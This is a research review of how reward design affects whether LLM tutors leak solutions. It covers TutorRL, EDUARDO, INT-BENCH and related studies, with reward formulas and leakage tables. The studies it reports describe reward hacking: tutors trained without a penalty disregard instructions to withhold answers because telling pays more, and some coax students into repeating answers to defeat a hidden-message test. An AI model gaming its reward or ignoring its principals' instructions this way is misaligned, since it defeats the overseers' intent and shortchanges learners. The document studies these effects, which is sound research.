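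A negative result would be weak evidence if the training were too light. In the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3, RLVR left the average benchmark score unchanged at 76.2, whereas R1-Zero became a far better solver. The researcher should therefore measure leakage at several points in a long run. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) tracked problem solving this way over 2,400 steps of RLVR on Tülu 3.1. If leakage rose steadily over such a run and stayed flat in the controls, that would be strong evidence that final-answer rewards strengthen the habit.

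## Knowing the answer without telling it

Final-answer training might make a model quicker to give an answer, but it also makes the model better at finding one. This helps with tutoring, because it is hard to judge a student's work without knowing the answer. A reasoning model can solve the problem in its hidden reasoning and then reply with a question. Strong problem solving could therefore improve coaching, as long as the model keeps the solution out of its reply.

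### Solving the shirt problem in private

A model could solve the problem and then look for a calculation that produces the student's answer of $48. Adding 20% of $40 to $40 does, so that is probably the student's mistake, and the model could ask, "20% of which price?"

Other wrong answers need different questions. A student who says $32 has probably taken another 20% off the sale price, so the tutor might ask whether the shirt cost more or less before the discount. A student who says $200 has probably divided by 0.2 instead of 0.8, so the tutor might ask what share of the price the customer still pays. A weak problem solver would struggle to tell these mistakes apart. It might even accept $48, because adding 20% back to the sale price looks reasonable.

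The same reasoning can also spoil the reply. The model has just written out a full solution, and it may turn the next line of that solution into a question for the student, such as "What is 40 ÷ 0.8?" It may also steer the student towards its own method. Suppose the student tries $52, finds that 20% off gives $41.60, and is about to try a lower price. This will lead to $50, but a model that has just solved the problem with 40 ÷ 0.8 might interrupt to teach the division.

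Developers can reduce this risk by splitting the work between a planner and a writer. *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (2026) describes a tutoring system called KELE, which plans the teaching separately from writing the reply. If the planner passed on only the advice to ask which price the 20% refers to, the writer would have no worked solution to copy, though it could still solve the shirt problem itself.

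### Teachers who already have the solution

In *AI Assistants Overassist*, Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested what models do when they know the answer from the start. In their benchmark, INT-BENCH, a small model plays a student and writes out its reasoning on 1,500 debugging problems, maths problems and brain teasers. A second model, the teacher, has the reference solution and reads the student's reasoning 50 characters at a time. After each chunk, it either waits or sends the one message it is allowed. The four teachers were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, gpt-oss-120B and DeepSeek-V3.2.

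The teachers intervened in 90% of episodes, on average after reading only 18% of the student's reasoning. On debugging problems and brain teasers, GPT-5.2 and gpt-oss usually intervened after the first instalment. Both models also intervened on at least 98% of the problems the student would have solved alone. In a follow-up test on debugging, telling GPT-5.2 to intervene only if truly necessary made no difference. Gemini 3 Flash intervened less often, at least in maths, where it did so in 37% of episodes.

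In a second condition, the teachers saw the student's whole attempt and whether the final answer was right before deciding whether to intervene. They intervened in 54% of episodes overall, and in fewer than 3% of episodes where the student had succeeded. They had the reference solution in both conditions, so the difference came from knowing more about the student's work. Much of the unnecessary help in the first condition came from not waiting to see what the student would do, which better problem solving would not fix.

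It could help once the student has answered, though. INT-BENCH told the teachers whether the answer was right, but a tutor facing a student who says $48 has to work that out, which a strong solver can do reliably.

Knowing more about the student had much less effect on what the teachers said. Teo and colleagues gave 30 of the brain teasers, with their solutions, to 50 people recruited online, who acted as teachers under the same two conditions. GPT-5.2 then sorted all the messages by how much they revealed. The table shows the three most revealing of the common categories, as percentages of each group's messages.

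| What the message revealed | People, reading in instalments | People, shown the full attempt | Models, reading in instalments | Models, shown the full attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full solution | 5.4 | 6.7 | 14.2 | 10.2 |
| Nearly complete solution | 29.7 | 14.3 | 45.1 | 51.2 |
| Key idea | 27.0 | 18.5 | 31.0 | 29.3 |

When shown the full attempt, the models gave fewer full solutions but slightly more that were nearly complete. Together, the two categories made up about 60% of their messages in both conditions.

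In one puzzle, BEETROOT changes into YOURSELF a few letters at a time, and the answer is "be true to yourself". After reading only the start of the student's first sentence, GPT-5.2 explained that BEETROOT sounds like "be true to" and that YOURSELF supplies the rest. One human teacher waited until the student had finished a long account of the changing letters, then suggested saying the phrase aloud.

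The comparison with people has some weaknesses. Full solutions made up about 48 of the models' 339 messages in the first condition and only 6 of the people's 111. When they could see a student's full attempt, the models wrote almost entirely to students who had failed, while people also wrote to students who had succeeded, sometimes just to praise them, which would make people's messages look less revealing. The models' instructions also asked them to teach "effectively and efficiently" and did not forbid giving the solution.

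A further test supports the idea that many messages gave too much away. Teo and colleagues made the student answer after reading the teacher's message, without further reasoning. This reduced the benefit of the help in maths, as expected if the student still had work to do. In debugging, the net gain rose from 17 percentage points to 24, perhaps because the message already contained the fix. The help did not reliably improve performance on new problems that needed the same skill.

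Teo and colleagues do not report how much hidden reasoning the teachers used. Their results show that knowing the answer does not make a model reveal less of it, but they do not show whether longer private reasoning would help.

### Teachers who have to find the answer

Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, compared teachers that had the reference answer with teachers that did not, using 13 open models as both students and teachers. The student attempts a problem and a program checks the answer. If it is wrong, the teacher comments on the mistake and the student tries again, up to ten attempts in all. The teacher may reason before commenting, but the student normally sees only the text between two feedback markers. If the software cannot find that text, the student receives everything the teacher wrote, so a formatting error can expose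 the hidden reasoning.

Cupiał and colleagues measured leakage by asking a judge model whether each reply gave away confidential information that made the problem trivial. They tested olympiad maths and language puzzles, always with the same student. No more than 5% of replies leaked. Teachers without the reference answer or solution leaked least, and the difference was largest among the smaller models.

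There are two plausible reasons for this pattern. Small models may lack the restraint a teacher needs to withhold an answer they have been given. Or the cause may be problem-solving ability rather than restraint, because small models may often fail to find the answer without the reference and so have none to reveal. A large model can often solve the problem unaided, which would explain why giving it the answer made less difference.

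The low leakage rate also depends on a fairly narrow definition. In one published exchange on a grid puzzle, gpt-oss-120B told the student exactly how to rotate each of the four shapes in the solution, so the student only had to draw the result. The audit did not cover grid puzzles, but this reply would probably count as leakage under the stricter definition in *The Assistance Dilemma*, which includes replies that leave only trivial work. The teachers were told to give "the most informative piece of information" short of the final answer, which may have encouraged such replies.

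Teachers gave more useful feedback when they had the answer, especially when they would have struggled to find it themselves. In a test with Gemma 4 models on the language puzzles, giving teachers the answer raised the share of problems that students solved within ten attempts from 19.5% to 46.3%. On olympiad maths, the students' average success rate over the ten attempts rose only from 42.8% to 47.5%. Giving teachers a full worked solution instead of the answer did not improve results further.

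The best solvers were not always the best teachers. When Cupiał and colleagues compared pairs of teachers on olympiad maths, the one that solved fewer problems on its first attempt got better results from the same student 41% of the time. Gemma 4 26B solved about 24% of the problems on its first attempt, against about 55% for gpt-oss-120B, but Gemma was the best teacher for 10 of the 13 students, including gpt-oss-120B.

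Gemma's first-attempt score probably understates its ability, since it reached 67% within ten attempts using its own feedback. The "best teacher" here is only the one whose student eventually solved the most problems, so a teacher could do well by giving very strong hints.

### Knowing what students get wrong

A tutor who solves the shirt problem learns that the answer is $50, but not that $48 is a common mistake. Predicting mistakes is a separate skill, and research on science teaching has linked it to how much a teacher's students learn. Worden, Heffernan and colleagues (2026) tested models on this skill in *Foundational ASSIST*, using 1.7 million answers from 5,000 students on an American maths platform. Two of the models are versions of Qwen3-Next-80B: Thinking, which reasons at length before answering, and Instruct, which does not.

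| Task | Instruct | Thinking | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the harder of two questions | 63.9% | 63.7% | 50.0% |
| Pick the question that better separates strong students from weak ones | 43.5% | 46.9% | 50.0% |
| Predict the commonest wrong answer | 47.9% | 40.2% | 35.8% |
| Predict the least common wrong answer | 39.7% | 20.5% | 35.8% |
| Predict whether a student will answer correctly | 54.0% | 55.8% | 51.3% |

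The baseline in the last row comes from always predicting a correct answer, and the others come from guessing at random.

The Thinking version was better at judging which questions separate strong students from weak ones, but both versions did worse than guessing. Worden and colleagues suspect that the models chose the harder question. A question that nearly everyone gets wrong reveals little about who understands the topic.

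The Thinking version was worse at predicting the most common wrong answer. The test had only 236 questions, so the gap is about 18 questions and could be due to chance. The 19-point gap on the least common wrong answer is less likely to be due to chance. Worden and colleagues suggest that long reasoning may lead the model to overthink concrete predictions like these.

None of this involved tutoring. A tutor that has already seen the student's answer of $48 needs to explain the mistake, not predict it, and long reasoning may well help with that. Being weak at prediction would matter more when the tutor is choosing an example or deciding which mistake to guard against. The two versions were also trained differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of long reasoning.

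### Rewarding the hidden reasoning

If a model reasons only about the solution, its reply may follow the solution too closely. Lee, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding How Models Think Pedagogically*, tried to prevent this by rewarding a tutor for thinking about the student. They used GRPO, sampling eight complete dialogues with a simulated student for each maths problem. The reward for a dialogue was

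r = r_sol + 0.75 · (r_ped − 1) + 0.3 · (r_think − 0.6).

Here r_sol is the share of eight attempts in which the student solves the problem after the dialogue. r_ped is 1 if two judges, one checking for leakage and the other for helpfulness, both accept the tutor's replies, and 0 otherwise. For the new score, r_think, GPT-4o-mini rates the hidden reasoning from 0 to 1 according to whether the tutor considers the student's likely misconceptions, plans a teaching strategy, connects the relevant concepts and aims for understanding rather than just a solution.

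On the shirt problem, hidden reasoning that contained only 40 ÷ 0.8 = 50 would probably score low. Reasoning that also explained how the student reached $48, and chose a question to address that mistake, should score higher. Suppose it scores 0.9, the judges accept the replies and the student succeeds in half the attempts. The reward is 0.5 + 0 + 0.09 = 0.59. If the tutor had leaked the answer, the reward would be 0.5 − 0.75 + 0.09 = −0.16. The reasoning score can change the reward by at most 0.3, which is too little to offset the 0.75 penalty for a leak.

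Lee and colleagues trained four versions of an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model. Two received a general instruction to guide the student without revealing the answer. The other two received a prompt based on the mathematician George Polya's four steps for solving a problem: understand it, make a plan, carry out the plan and look back. One version in each pair also received the reward for reasoning. The table shows results on 500 new problems. "Gain" is the rise in the student's success rate after tutoring.

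| Prompt | Reasoning rewarded | Gain | Leak rate | Judged helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | No | 28.1 points | 18.0% | 73.0% |
| General | Yes | 28.4 points | 18.2% | 76.4% |
| Polya | No | 27.5 points | 21.4% | 76.6% |
| Polya | Yes | 29.4 points | 17.2% | 77.6% |

The reward for reasoning reduced leakage only with the Polya prompt, and much of that reduction only offset the extra leakage that came with the prompt. A tutor told to carry out a plan step by step may do the steps for the student. The best version's leakage was less than one point below the simplest version's. Lee and colleagues give no error bars, and with 500 problems even the four-point drop could be due to chance.

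GPT-4o-mini also judged leakage and helpfulness in both training and testing, so the tutors may have partly learned to satisfy that judge. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a review of research on AI tutors, warns that high scores for teaching quality do not by themselves show that students learn.

Lee and colleagues also tested larger models without tutor training, all with reasoning switched on. With the general prompt, GPT-5.2 never leaked the answer, but Gemini 3 Pro had a leak rate of 39%. Both could work out the answer privately and had instructions not to reveal it, so being able to reason privately did not ensure that a model kept the answer to itself.

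### Switching reasoning on and off

Lee and colleagues credit reasoning itself with a much larger improvement. Their simplest reasoning tutor had a leak rate of 18%, compared with 30% for the tutor without reasoning, and raised the student's success rate by 28 points instead of 12. But the tutor without reasoning was Qwen2.5-7B, while the reasoning tutors started from a newer model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. The improvement could come from the newer model, the reasoning or both.

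A fairer comparison would use the same model with its reasoning switched on and off, which Qwen3 allows. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that Qwen3's developers trained the largest versions on a mixture of replies with and without reasoning, and that the smaller versions learned both modes from the largest. A researcher could give one Qwen3 model the student's $48 in each mode, with the same instruction to coach, and compare how often it found the mistake and how much of the solution it revealed.

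A third condition would turn the model's reasoning off but put the worked solution in its prompt. If the model coached as well as it did with reasoning on, the main benefit of reasoning would be knowing the answer. If it coached worse, thinking about the student's mistake or planning the reply would probably matter too. If it revealed more than it did with reasoning off and no solution, having the solution would be part of the problem.

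The researcher should run this test before training the model further. *Thinking Leakage* (2026) reports that training with reasoning switched off can pull a model back towards its reasoning mode. A tutor trained that way might still reason when the switch is off, which would make the two modes look more alike than they are.

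## Rewarding a tutor when its student gets the answer right

A verifier can't mark a coaching question, but it can mark the answer a student gives afterwards. *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues, 2025) uses this to train a tutor. In its method, TutorRL, the tutor talks with a simulated student and earns reward if the student then solves the problem correctly. On the shirt problem, the tutor could now earn reward for asking "20% of which price?" if the question led the student to $50. It could earn more by simply telling the student the answer is $50.

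### The dialogue and the reward

The tutor started as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct played the student. Every problem had a single numerical answer and was fairly hard for the student, which had solved it in 1% to 60% of 64 attempts. On average, the student solved about 25% of the problems alone and the untrained tutor about 66%. The tutor received the problem without its answer.

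About half the dialogues began with an attempt by the student and the rest with a message from the tutor. The tutor was told to guide the student to a complete understanding and never to reveal the answer. After at most 16 turns, the student wrote eight full solutions with the whole dialogue still in view. The share of correct solutions is r_sol.

A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model also judged each dialogue, using two sets of instructions. One asked whether the tutor had given away the answer or solved key steps without the student. The other asked whether the tutor's messages were short and natural and left most of the talking to the student. The judge applied each set twice, and r_ped was 1 if it accepted the dialogue every time and 0 otherwise. The reward was

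r = r_sol + (r_ped − 1) · λ.

The reward is r_sol for an accepted dialogue and r_sol − λ for a rejected one. Lee and colleagues used the same two terms, with λ = 0.75, when they added their reward for hidden reasoning.

Suppose coaching leads the student to $50 in half of the eight attempts and the judge accepts the dialogue. The reward is then 0.5. If the tutor tells the student the answer, the student writes $50 every time, but the judge rejects the dialogue, so the reward is 1 − λ. Giving the answer therefore earns a higher reward whenever λ is below 0.5.

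| λ | Reward for telling | Reward for coaching |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained the tutor with GRPO, sampling eight dialogues for each problem. If the tutor told the answer in three of them and coached in five, with λ = 0 each telling dialogue would get an advantage of +1.29 and each coaching dialogue −0.77. With λ = 0.75 the signs would reverse. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, λ = 0.4 would produce the same advantages as λ = 0 in this simple group. Real groups would be less clear-cut because the student's success varies between dialogues.

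The break-even value of λ also depends on the problem. If coaching would bring the student to the answer only one time in ten, telling earns a higher expected reward unless λ is above 0.9. A moderate penalty can therefore favor coaching on easier problems but still favor telling on harder ones, which made up most of the training set. Once λ is above 1, a rejected dialogue cannot receive a higher reward than an accepted one, because r_sol is at most 1.

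If the judge rejects all eight dialogues, even a large λ has no effect. Subtracting the same penalty from every reward leaves the advantages unchanged, so GRPO most strongly reinforces the dialogue after which the student did best, which may well be the one that revealed the most about the solution. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues also tried a "hard" version of the reward that avoids this by giving every rejected dialogue −λ, however well the student does afterwards.

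### Leakage with and without the penalty

Each training run was short, using about a fifth of the 10,000 training problems and about 300 updates, and cost roughly $400 in computing time. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues then tested the tutors on 500 new problems and used Gemma 3 27B, a model from a different family, to judge leakage. In the table, "gain" is the rise in the student's success rate from before the dialogue to after it, and the pedagogy score is the average Ped-RM score across all the tutor's replies.

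| Tutor | Gain (points) | Dialogues with leakage | Pedagogy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% | −0.2 |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% | −2.8 |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% | 2.7 |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% | 3.9 |
| λ = 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% | 3.2 |
| λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% | 3.6 |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% | 4.4 |

With no penalty (λ = 0), leakage tripled, even though the tutor was still instructed never to reveal the answer. In one published dialogue, the problem was to find the sum of all values of x that make a complicated power equal 1. This tutor opened with "Let's break it down together", then worked through every case and gave the final sum before the student had written anything.

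The student's success rate rose about as sharply, but much of the gain probably came from copying the tutor's answers. A gain of 36 points from a starting rate of about 25% puts the student at about 61%, close to the 66% of problems that the untrained tutor could solve by itself. A student who copied the tutor's answers would do about as well as the tutor.

Training with λ = 0 made the tutor much more likely to give students its solutions, but it did not make the tutor better at solving problems. On the grade-school word problems in MathTutorBench, the tutor scored 87% before training and 86% after.

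Besides the student's answer, the λ = 0 reward included small terms for the format of the dialogue. One was a bonus of 0.1 for ending the dialogue early, which a tutor can easily do by announcing the answer. But the bonus was part of the general set-up, and tutors trained with a larger λ leaked far less, so it can't account for much of the difference between 89.5% and 10.6%.

With λ = 0.75, the tutor had about a third of the untrained model's leakage and more than twice its gain. Raising λ to 1.5 halved the leakage again but reduced the student's gain by four points. Between these two values, the results don't follow a steady trend. The tutor with λ = 1.0 leaked more than the one with λ = 0.75, and λ = 1.25 gave a larger gain than either. A difference of eight points in leakage is larger than chance would usually produce in 500 test dialogues, so the training itself may give different results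 from run to run. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues warn that learning from simulated dialogues can be unstable. That is a reason to distrust small differences between neighbouring values of λ, but the jump at λ = 0 is many times larger.

### Why the student's success still matters

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues tested the hard version of the reward without r_sol, so the tutor was rewarded only for satisfying the judge. Leakage fell to 3.4%, the lowest of all their tutors, but the student gained only 7.6 points, less than with the untrained model. Google's teaching model LearnLM 2.0 Flash showed a similar pattern, with leakage of 0.9% and a gain of 4.3 points. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues suggest that LearnLM may withhold too much when a student needs more direct help.

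A low gain is hard to interpret when the student can see the dialogue during the test. It may mean that the hints were of little use, or only that the student had nothing to copy. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues did not test the student later or on a different problem, and no real students took part.

Rewarding the student's success also tests whether the tutor's mathematics is right, which the judge is not instructed to check. In one published dialogue, the λ = 0.75 tutor got the mathematics wrong. In the problem, someone means to square a number on a calculator but presses the square-root key by mistake and gets 9. The number must have been 81, so the answer should have been 81² = 6,561. The tutor led the student to 81, announced that 81 was the correct answer, and added, "we're not giving the answer away". It then asked for the answer again and praised the student for working it out alone.

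The tutor in this dialogue stated the final answer before asking for it, and the answer was wrong. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues nevertheless present it as an example of good guidance. Neither set of instructions required the judge to check the tutor's statements for accuracy, so a dialogue like this could pass. If the student then wrote 81 in all eight solutions, r_sol would be 0, the only sign in the reward that anything had gone wrong.

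The judge may also miss smaller leaks. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues report that tutors trained with a low penalty often gave away parts of the answer in questions such as "2+3=?". Asking "What is 40 ÷ 0.8?" about the shirt would be a similar leak.

### Tutors with hidden reasoning

Two of the tutors also had versions that wrote hidden reasoning before each reply. During training, these versions received up to 0.5 extra reward for putting this reasoning between the correct markers.

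| Tutor | Gain (points) | Dialogues with leakage | Pedagogy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% | 4.4 |
| λ = 1.5, with hidden reasoning | 17.0 | 7.4% | 4.9 |
| Hard version, λ = 1.0 | 12.6 | 5.3% | 4.2 |
| Hard version, with hidden reasoning | 20.5 | 6.9% | 4.3 |

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues describe the effect of hidden reasoning as a slight improvement, which is true of the pedagogy score. The gain rose in one pair and fell in the other. Leakage was up to two points higher with reasoning in both pairs, which could be chance. So there is no sign that hidden reasoning made a tutor much better at withholding the answer, though there was little leakage left to remove.

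The tutor's reasoning took different forms. In a problem about perpendicular vectors, the tutor privately set up the equation and noted how to finish the problem, then asked the student to find the relationship between the two unknowns. In a problem about two dice, the student had worked out which points a circle must enclose and arrived at 37. The tutor privately traced the mistake to how the student had measured the largest distance from the centre, then asked the student to check that distance again. The reasoning in the dice problem is closer to the kind that Lee and colleagues rewarded.

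### How much mathematics the tutor kept

Training a model to hold back solutions might make it worse at finding them. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues tested the hard version of TutorRL for this effect and compared it with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on about 14,000 samples from dialogues the judge had accepted.

| Model | Grade-school problems (GSM8K) | Competition problems (MATH500) |
|---|---|---|
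| Before training | 86.8% | 75.4% |
| TutorRL, hard version | 86.1% | 73.6% |
| TutorRL, hard version with hidden reasoning | 85.3% | 76.8% |
| SFT on accepted dialogues | 79.5% | 66.0% |

The tutor lost at most two points on either test after reinforcement learning, but lost seven on one and nine on the other after SFT. This agrees with the evidence that models forget less when they learn from their own samples. But SFT used a learning rate 40 times as high, so the larger losses may have come from much larger updates rather than from imitation itself. A third method, which trained the model on pairs of better and worse dialogues, did not measurably harm its mathematics.

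The small loss applies to the hard version and may not hold for other settings. On MathTutorBench's word problems, accuracy fell from 87% to 79% with λ = 0.75 and to 83% with λ = 1.25. The λ = 0.75 tutor, which had the best balance of leakage and student success, lost about as much on that test as the SFT model, which scored 77%.

SFT trained the model only on dialogues that the judge accepted, yet the model leaked the answer in 36.0% of its own dialogues, more than before training. Training on pairs of dialogues gave a leak rate of 35.6%. Only reinforcement learning with a penalty reduced leakage. It was also the only one of the three methods in which the tutor kept producing new dialogues as it changed, so each new way of giving the answer away could lower its reward.

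### Single replies from a tutor that leaks

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues also tested the λ = 0 tutor, which gave away nine solutions in ten, on MathTutorBench, which judges single replies. The table shows how often each model's reply beat the human teacher's.

| Tutor | Ordinary prompt | Prompt with coaching advice |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37% | 60% |
| λ = 0 | 39% | 62% |
| λ = 0.75 | 48% | 70% |
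| λ = 1.25 | 57% | 72% |

The λ = 0 tutor did no worse than the model it started from, and it scored three or four points higher on the benchmark's harder conversations. But its replies in its own dialogues averaged −2.8 on Ped-RM, down from −0.2 before training.

The tutor probably wrote different replies in its own dialogues than on MathTutorBench. A failure of Ped-RM to detect leaked solutions is an unlikely explanation, because its scores for the tutor were clearly lower in the full dialogues. In its own dialogues, the tutor often sent the first message and could solve the problem there, as it did with the sum of the values of x. MathTutorBench starts from a conversation already under way, and a model may imitate the teacher's earlier messages. The instructions also differed, and the tutor had learned to leak solutions under one particular set.

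If that is right, the habit was surprisingly local, since training made telling the normal response in one kind of maths tutoring but left no trace of it in another. A habit that a model picked up while solving maths problems alone would have to generalise further to affect its tutoring. But the benefits of the penalty did carry over, since the tutors with λ = 0.75 and λ = 1.25 both beat the human teacher more often than the original model did. What a model learns in the dialogues can therefore affect its single replies, and the result for λ = 0 does not show that telling would never carry over.

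### The same tutor under a stricter test

In October 2026, Macina and colleagues retested the released model, TutorRL-7B. It leaked in 83% of dialogues (95% confidence interval: 79% to 86%), compared with 93% for the model it was built from. In the 2025 tests, every tutor trained with a penalty had leaked in at most about a quarter of its dialogues.

The test conditions changed a good deal between the two years, so the tutor may have behaved much the same in both. In the later test, a tutor leaks the answer if it names the key method before the student has attempted anything, or asks a question that already contains the key step. The 2025 judge checked whether the tutor revealed too much too early, which leaves more room for leading questions. The later test also replaced Gemma with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, gave the tutor instructions it had never seen in training, and always had the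 student speak first.

The comparison with the original model is safer, since both took the later test under the same conditions. It shows a reduction of ten points, much smaller than the 2025 results would suggest. The tutor may have learned to give hints that only just satisfied its training judge, many of which then failed the later test's stricter standard. The published description of the model, eth-nlped's *TutorRL 7B*, gives no value for λ, so the 83% can't be matched with any single row of the 2025 results. On single replies, TutorRL-7B again looked better than its leakage would suggest, beating the human teacher 67% of the time, compared with 60% for the original model.

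In *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks* (2026), an untrained 7-billion-parameter Qwen tutor gave the answer to an ordinary simulated student in 14% of conversations, and far more often when the student tried to extract it. The study separately counts conversations in which the student reached the answer by following hints, which happened in 61% of cases.

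### A reward that pays for telling

TutorRL comes close to the controlled experiment that is missing for ordinary maths training. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained each tutor from the same model, with the same problems, student and algorithm, and changed the weight of a single penalty. One tutor leaked the solution in 89.5% of dialogues and another in 10.6%. This is strong evidence that a correctness reward teaches a tutor to give solutions away when that is the easiest way to earn the reward. An instruction in the prompt did not prevent this, because ignoring it earned more reward. The Qwen3 models that went back to thinking mode had learned to act against their prompt in the same way.

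In TutorRL, every training dialogue gave the λ = 0 tutor a student and an instruction to withhold the answer, and the tutor received more reward each time it disregarded that instruction. Ordinary final-answer training on maths problems has no student to tell and no such instruction, so a habit of giving full solutions learned there would have to generalise to tutoring. TutorRL does not test whether it does.

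In one more run, a researcher could train the same Qwen model to solve the same problems alone, then put it through the same 500 dialogues to see whether leakage stayed near 29% or rose towards 90%. The code is public, and the run should cost less than the $400 needed for a TutorRL run, because the training would need no simulated student or judge.

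## Testing the student on a new problem with the tutor's words removed

TutorRL needed a penalty for giving away the solution because its student was tested on the tutored problem with the tutor's messages still in view. In EDUARDO, Macina and colleagues tried to remove the incentive to give solutions away by testing the student on a different problem and hiding everything the tutor wrote.

### The shirt and the coat

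After the tutor and student finish the $40 shirt problem, the student gets a near-transfer problem, which has the same solution structure but different numbers or a different story. For example, a coat costs $60 after a 25% discount, and the student has to find the original price. The answer is $60 ÷ 0.75 = $80. A student who still adds 25% of the sale price back will answer $75.

During the test, the student can reread the earlier conversation, but each of the tutor's messages is replaced with the word "(hidden)". If the tutor announced that the shirt cost $50 and the student replied "OK, thanks", nothing left in the conversation helps with the new problem. But a student who answered the tutor's question "20% of which price?" with "the original one, so $40 is 80% of it, and 40 ÷ 0.8 = 50" can reread that working and use the same method for the coat.

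A tutor can still earn reward by giving the answer if the student repeats it, because the student's words remain when the tutor's are removed. During development, Macina and colleagues saw tutors give the answer and then ask the student to say it back.

The student is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, as in TutorRL. The researchers don't instruct it to act confused, so its mistakes are real. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the new problems, and the researchers kept one only if Gemini reached the same answer when it solved the problem afresh. This gave them 8,671 pairs of original and new problems. Working alone, the student solved about 29% of the original problems and 28% of the new ones, so the two sets were about equally hard.

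### Gain, checks and penalty

Before any tutoring, the student attempts the new problem 16 times. The share of correct attempts is p_pre. After the dialogue it makes 16 more attempts, which give p_post. If the student has improved, the gain is

gain = (p_post − p_pre) / (1 − p_pre),

which is the improvement as a share of the largest improvement possible. A student who goes from 0.40 to 0.55 has gained 0.15 out of a possible 0.60, so the gain is 0.15/0.60 = 0.25. Going from 0.80 to 0.85 also gives 0.25. If the student does worse, the gain is the plain difference, so a fall from 0.40 to 0.30 gives −0.10.

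A judge model, Qwen3.6-27B, also runs two checks on the part of the dialogue the student could see, voting three times on each. A dialogue fails the first check if the tutor told the student anything incorrect or confirmed a wrong answer, as the TutorRL tutor did in the calculator problem. It fails the second if the tutor gave away the solution, even by phrasing a step as a question, so "What is 40 ÷ 0.8?" should fail. A dialogue that fails either check scores −0.2, however much the student improved.

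A positive reward starts to shrink once a message exceeds 150 tokens or the hidden reasoning behind it exceeds 512. If every message were 300 tokens long, a gain of 0.25 would produce a reward of only 0.125.

Macina and colleagues argue that the penalty doesn't need to be weighted as carefully as TutorRL's, because giving the student the solution no longer raises the gain. They used the same settings for models with 4, 9, 14 and 27 billion parameters.

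### A behaviour that costs nothing

Macina and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model again with one part of the method missing each time, to find out what each part does. They tested every version on 494 new problems, with Gemini 3.1 Pro judging leakage. The last column shows how often Ped-RM scored the tutor's reply above a human teacher's in recorded dialogues.

| Version of the 4B tutor | Gain on the new problem | Dialogues with leakage | Replies that beat the teacher's |
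|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.25 | 31% | 78% |
| Without the two checks | 0.23 | 61% | 65% |
| Tested on the tutored problem instead | 0.23 | 47% | 56% |
| With the tutor's words left in view | 0.24 | 13% (unreliable) | 65% |

Without the checks, the tutor gave away the solution about twice as often, although it was instructed never to state the final answer first. The student gained almost as much with or without the checks. The new test removed most of the reward for giving away the solution, but it did not make doing so worse than coaching.

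That isn't enough because of how the training update is calculated. EDUARDO's training algorithm, a variant of GRPO, compares 16 dialogues for each problem. Suppose the tutor tells the student the solution in eight of them and coaches in the other eight, and the student gains 0.24 each time. The rewards are equal, so every advantage in the GRPO formula is zero and the tutor doesn't learn to prefer either approach. With the checks, the eight telling dialogues earn −0.2. The mean is then 0.02 and the standard deviation 0.22, so coaching gets an advantage of +1 and telling −1.

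Macina and colleagues conclude that "a behavior that costs nothing is not unlearned". If a model already tends to give students the answer, whether from pretraining, human feedback or final-answer rewards, later training that merely stops rewarding the habit may leave it in place. The training has to score giving the answer lower than coaching.

However, the ablation doesn't show whether the version without checks already had the habit behind its 61% leak rate or acquired it in training, because the untrained 4B model sent too many empty messages for its own leak rate to mean much.

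Likewise, if ordinary maths training rarely penalizes hints, a model that could coach before the training may not unlearn how. This is a reason to doubt that final-answer training must damage coaching.

Macina and colleagues say the checks determine whether the tutor gives away the answer, while the new test problem shapes how it teaches. But the choice of test problem also affected leakage, which rose from 31% to 47% when the student was tested on the tutored problem with the checks still in force. The student can use a leaked answer on that test, so training can reward the tutor for leaks that the training judge misses.

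In the version in the last row, 27% of the tutor's turns arrived empty and 40% of dialogues broke off early, so the 13% figure is not evidence that hiding the tutor's words increases leakage. Each row comes from one training run at one model size, and a second run could give different figures. The gap between 31% and 61% is, however, far too large to be due to chance in the choice of test problems.

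### Results from 4 to 27 billion parameters

| Model | Leakage: before → after | Gain: before → after | Replies that beat the teacher's: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 17% (unreliable) → 31% | 0.10 → 0.25 | 30% → 78% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 23% (unreliable) → 25% | 0.22 → 0.25 | 38% → 82% |
| Qwen3-14B | 98% → 32% | 0.19 → 0.21 | 70% → 71% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 9% → 9% | 0.22 → 0.29 | 82% → 89% |

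Leakage fell most clearly in the 14B model, from 98% of dialogues to 32%. Before training, about a quarter of its dialogues broke off early, but that would hide leaks rather than add them, so the fall is real. The 27B model already leaked in only 9% of dialogues before training, and that rate did not change. Some of its remaining leaks may be ones the training judge did not count.

The 14B model gave away the solution in far fewer lessons, but its single-reply scores hardly improved. Those scores again did not reflect a large change in whole dialogues.

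The student's gain is an even poorer guide to teaching. The student gained 0.19 with the 14B model before training, which gave the solution nearly every time, and 0.21 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did so in 5% of dialogues. Even with the 4B model, whose messages were mostly empty, the student gained 0.10, presumably because the student had already worked on one problem of the same kind. For this reason, Macina and colleagues base their claims about teaching on outside benchmarks.

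One of these is their 100-moment version of TutorMoments, with and without the rubric in the prompt.
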